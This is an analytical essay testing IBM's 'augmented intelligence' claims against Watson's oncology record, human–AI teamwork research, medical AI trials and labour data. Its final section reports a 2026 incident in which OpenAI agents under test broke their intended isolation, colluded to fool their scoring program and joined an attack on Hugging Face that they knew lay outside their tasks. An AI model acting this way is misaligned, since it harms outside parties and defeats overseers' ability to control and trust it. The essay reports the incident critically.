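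All 323 of those results came from seven genes. The board worked from a list of genes worth acting on, Watson proposed eight more, and a UNC committee accepted seven. For most of these patients, the new finding meant possible entry to a clinical trial, not a drug already known to work. It is reasonable to ask whether UNC needed Watson or only a longer list. Patel and colleagues answer that any list soon goes out of date. For nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, a relevant trial had opened within the month before Watson's analysis. That supports their point, but it also makes the comparison uneven, since a board that met in 2012 could not have known about a trial that opened in 2015. Even so, UNC's list still lacked all eight genes when Watson ran.

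Few of these findings could still help anyone. Of the 323 patients, 98 had died, 145 had no sign of disease, and 33 had withdrawn or lost contact. That left 47 whose treatment might have changed, fewer than one in twenty of the original group. As far as the researchers knew, nobody entered a trial because of what Watson found. The 25 authors, 12 of whom worked for IBM, acknowledge that identifying a target "does not necessarily translate into patient benefit".

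The study also fits poorly with Kelly's claim that a person and a machine together always beat the machine. A board that used Watson would have missed less. But on this measure Watson alone found everything the board found, and the committee's main change to the new list was to remove one gene. The study did not test doctors and Watson working together.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's most troubled cancer product was a different one, Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of it, which Scientific American also ran as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT's reporters found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system how they would treat each kind of patient. Watson searched the literature for articles to accompany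 the advice, but it didn't base the advice on those articles or on which patients had lived longest.

Kelly promised that any physician could click through Watson's reasoning. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread there. Kang could read the evidence, but he couldn't find out why Watson had applied it to these patients.

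Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at a Florida hospital said staff described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". A hospital in Denmark rejected the system after finding that its own doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases. Agreement elsewhere reached 96 percent for some cancers, but that shows only that Watson could match what doctors already did. IBM had run no clinical trial. Andrew Norden, who had recently left a senior health post at IBM, asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because nobody doubts what happens without a parachute, while good oncologists often disagree about the best treatment.

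The Texas project that Kelly had dismissed was at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving it. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said it was much harder than expected to teach a machine to read medical records, with their shorthand and mistakes. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal patterns that would improve care. An audit also found breaches of purchasing rules under Chin's leadership. IBM said the project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

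More serious problems emerged in July 2018, when STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson. The documents attributed these to training on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) notes that IBM executives had known of the flaws. No patients were harmed, according to Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018).

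In August *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or cut back oncology projects with Watson. Kelly had given the paper an interview, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. He replied under his own name in IBM's *Setting the Record Straight* (2018), writing that such stories "distort and ignore facts". He said IBM had bet on healthcare because AI could help to solve medical problems and because the company saw an enormous business opportunity, Medtec China reported. That October IBM chose him to take over Watson Health, according to KFF Health News' *Head of IBM Watson Health To Depart Following Three Years At Helm* (2018). In 2022 IBM sold the business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of what it had spent building it.

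### Motive and truth

IBM's executives were fairly open about wanting to reassure people and make money. Those motives largely explain why the company used the phrase, but they don't show whether it was accurate, since a company may choose a true description because it sells. "Augmented intelligence" implies that the machine improves a person's judgement and that the person stays in charge. Watson for Oncology is poor evidence that the machine improves judgement, because nobody had shown that patients did better with it.

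Watson's failures are oddly reassuring about human control. Doctors who disagreed with its advice could ignore it, and the Danish hospital didn't buy it. But it is easy for doctors to stay in charge when the advice adds little to what they already know. STAT also described a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where Watson may well have done the most good. The general doctors there followed its suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time.

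## How the claims about teamwork, jobs and control have held up

Kelly claimed that a person and a machine together always beat either one alone, and he cited freestyle chess as proof. The claim can be true only if the person catches some of the machine's mistakes. If a doctor follows nearly all of Watson's suggestions, as the general doctors in Mongolia did, the two together will do about as well as Watson alone.

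### Freestyle chess

Freestyle chess lets players consult computers, books and each other during a game. It grew out of Advanced Chess, which Garry Kasparov introduced in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue.

The famous case is a 2005 tournament that two American amateurs won under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, they used three computers and four chess programs and had no help from grandmasters. Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player that far behind could expect to score about one point in 300 games. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reproduces Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were unusually good at "coaching" their machines to look deeply into a position. He added that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player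 with a weak laptop. Kelly's claim was therefore true of chess in 2005.

But the programs kept improving. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (2010), the mathematician Timothy Chow wrote that Advanced Chess had not really caught on because "the amount that the human can contribute keeps shrinking". He expected future gains to come mainly from the machines. Seven years later, Kelly told the Techonomy audience that man and machine always win.

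A partner may still have something to add. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Leela, a chess program far stronger than any person, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. The team had a high potential to beat both of its members if something could pick the right partner's move in each position. But a network that Shoresh trained to do the picking did better than a chess expert, so the best version of this team has no person in it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, fairly concludes that the history of human–computer chess is neither simply a success nor simply a failure of collaboration, which is a much weaker claim than "always".

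### What the experiments measured

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 percent of diagnoses right, an AI alone gets 80 percent, and the doctor using the AI gets 76 percent. This is human augmentation, because the doctor now diagnoses six more patients in every hundred correctly, but it isn't human–AI synergy, because the AI alone would have diagnosed four more correctly than the pair.

A competent doctor could produce a result like this by correcting six of the AI's twenty mistakes but overruling it in ten of the eighty cases where it was right. A person with the final say improves on the AI's accuracy only if they fix more errors than they introduce.

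*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

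So the experiments support augmentation and contradict Kelly's stronger claim. They also give some idea of when he would be right. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

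The same pattern held across the whole collection. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This weakens Kelly's hope that AI would raise the weaker decisions to the standard of the best, because the people who most need the advice may be the least able to tell when it is wrong. As AI improves, it will also be better than people at more tasks, as it was with the hotel reviews.

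In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as Kelly recommended. Many systems also showed a confidence level or an explanation, as Watson did, but neither made a significant difference to the results. The results were more promising for open-ended creative work than for choosing from fixed options. In creative work, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19, but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance.

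In Kelly's defence, the review covered only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, so it left out tasks that need both. Hospitals also care about more than average accuracy, and a doctor who lowers it slightly but prevents a few disastrous errors may be well worth having.

The experiments are also old for the field, and few used the language models that people now work with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and used AI agents to find and read the studies. In 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The automated reading could also contain mistakes, because the authors checked only 30 papers at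 each stage.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which is closer to Licklider's division of labour than to a doctor reviewing a recommendation. These are correlations, so they don't prove that splitting up the work caused the improvement.

### Doctors and language models

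Medicine was Kelly's favourite example, and recent trials have tested the kind of partnership he had in mind. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

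Beginners can gain far more. In a trial with 68 medical students (*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*), those who had a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those who didn't.

Kelly's best argument was about places with too few specialists, and a trial in Kenya comes close to testing it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the trial, which followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 2025. About half of the 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but aren't doctors, had a language model built into their records system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the range of uncertainty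 included no benefit. The assistance was safe, but failures were so rare in both groups that it had little room to reduce them.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the clearest case of synergy, in which combining the diagnoses of several people and several AI systems gave better results than people or AI alone. The research drew on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. People and machines made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Kelly was right that the two have something to offer each other, but the gain came from pooling their answers, not from a person weighing the machine's advice and then deciding. A hospital that wanted this gain would have to let the combined answer override the doctor's.

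Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, drew more attention than any of these. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, introduced the test, which turns 304 difficult published cases into a simulation. Whoever takes it starts with a short description of the patient and must ask questions and order medical tests before making a diagnosis.

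Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases correctly, against 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The physicians were generalists, as Revell points out in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), and hospitals would normally send cases this hard to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says that the simulation also couldn't show whether patients would fare better, and that a hospital study is planned.

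These scores are for physicians and AI working separately, so they don't measure how well a physician using MAI-DxO would do. The gap still matters for Kelly's claim, because a doctor who is right in 36 percent of cases has to be very selective about overruling a system that is right in 83 percent. The earlier experiments give little reason to expect doctors to be that selective.

### Jobs

Kelly expected work to become more interesting and more valuable, but the most striking recent figures are about people who were never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary co-founded. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace.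 Since April 2023, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had not lost their jobs but were "not being hired in the first place."

The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The gap of 1.5 million jobs also depends on the trend line, and would be smaller if white-collar growth was going to slow anyway. Entry-level postings are perhaps stronger evidence. In the year to June 2026, they were 3 to 8 percent below their recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

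This seems to have affected new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, looks at people whose college majors lead to work that AI can do. For the most exposed, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them worked in lower-paying sectors.

Other evidence points to little or no loss of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked an AI model to do, and found no detectable effect on employment. But real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, and by 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter. Edlich and Slok think employers kept their workers but did not pass the gains on to them. Part of the fall may be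 a return to normal, because low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast after the pandemic.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. A company whose experienced staff get more done with AI can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. Everyone who works there has an AI assistant, so the company can truthfully say that it augments its staff, but a graduate it would have hired a few years ago might reasonably say that the same software replaced them. Kelly's argument that people always move on to new and more valuable skills doesn't account for the decline in junior jobs, where people used to learn many of those skills.

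### IBM's own staff

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office work such as human resources. IBM had about 26,000 jobs that did not involve customers, and he expected AI and automation to replace roughly 30 percent of them, or about 7,800, within five years.

Two years later Krishna told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings let it hire more programmers and salespeople. In February 2026 Nickle LaMoreaux, who runs human resources at IBM, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. IBM had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine code and more time with customers.

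This is the best evidence for Kelly's view of jobs, and it comes from the company he helped to shape. But a tripling may be large or small depending on the starting number, and IBM sells AI, so it should expect to need more people when AI does well. It also doesn't follow that the people who used to process personnel forms became programmers.

Kelly assumed that businesses would choose augmentation because it was worth more to them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, also prefers augmentation but does not expect the market to deliver it. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he argues that machines that imitate people become substitutes for them and weaken their bargaining power over pay, while machines that let people do new things make them harder to replace. Both can be profitable, but he thinks the incentives favour imitation too much. Researchers measure their systems against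 human performance, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work, and the US taxes wages more heavily than income from capital.

The trap Brynjolfsson describes is that people who lose their economic value also lose the bargaining power, and eventually the political power, that they would need to change course. If he is right, a firm will automate when that is cheaper, even if it calls its software augmentation and sincerely believes in the idea. He proposes changing the incentives, for example by taxing labour and capital more evenly. The weak point in his argument is that machines that augment workers are hard to tell apart in advance from machines that replace them, since the same program may help a senior lawyer and make a junior one unnecessary.

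### Agents that act without approval

Watson produced a ranked list and took no further action until a person responded. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, usually without anyone approving each one. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to fool the program that scored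 them. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it relied on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Still, the main facts are not in much doubt, and METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

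The agents decided how to reach their goal, so Kelly's denial of autonomy could hold only in the sense that people set the goals. That defence is shaky, although it has some force because OpenAI had chosen the test and the agents were trying to pass it. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, though no person had given them a group to work for. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so it would be very odd to say that people still made the decisions.

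Watson could not have done anything like this, so the incident is little evidence about Watson itself. But Tallinn's point that somebody has to engineer human control looks much stronger than it did in 2017.

This does not settle whether Kelly was wrong about superintelligence. An agent can do damage without being better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and hundreds of agents working together can do more. Microsoft now uses the word "superintelligence" for a diagnostic system, but beating generalist doctors at simulated cases is a much narrower achievement. Kelly was calm partly because he believed businesses would not want autonomous AI, and that reason no longer holds because companies now compete to sell it.

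IBM's published principles still say that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. But its watsonx Orchestrate product lets customers build agents and use them in areas such as human resources, sales and procurement, and IBM sells separate software for monitoring AI systems. By IBM's count, its own AskHR agent handles 94 percent of common questions from employees. It passes the rest to people, who mostly see only the cases that the software flags as ones it can't handle.
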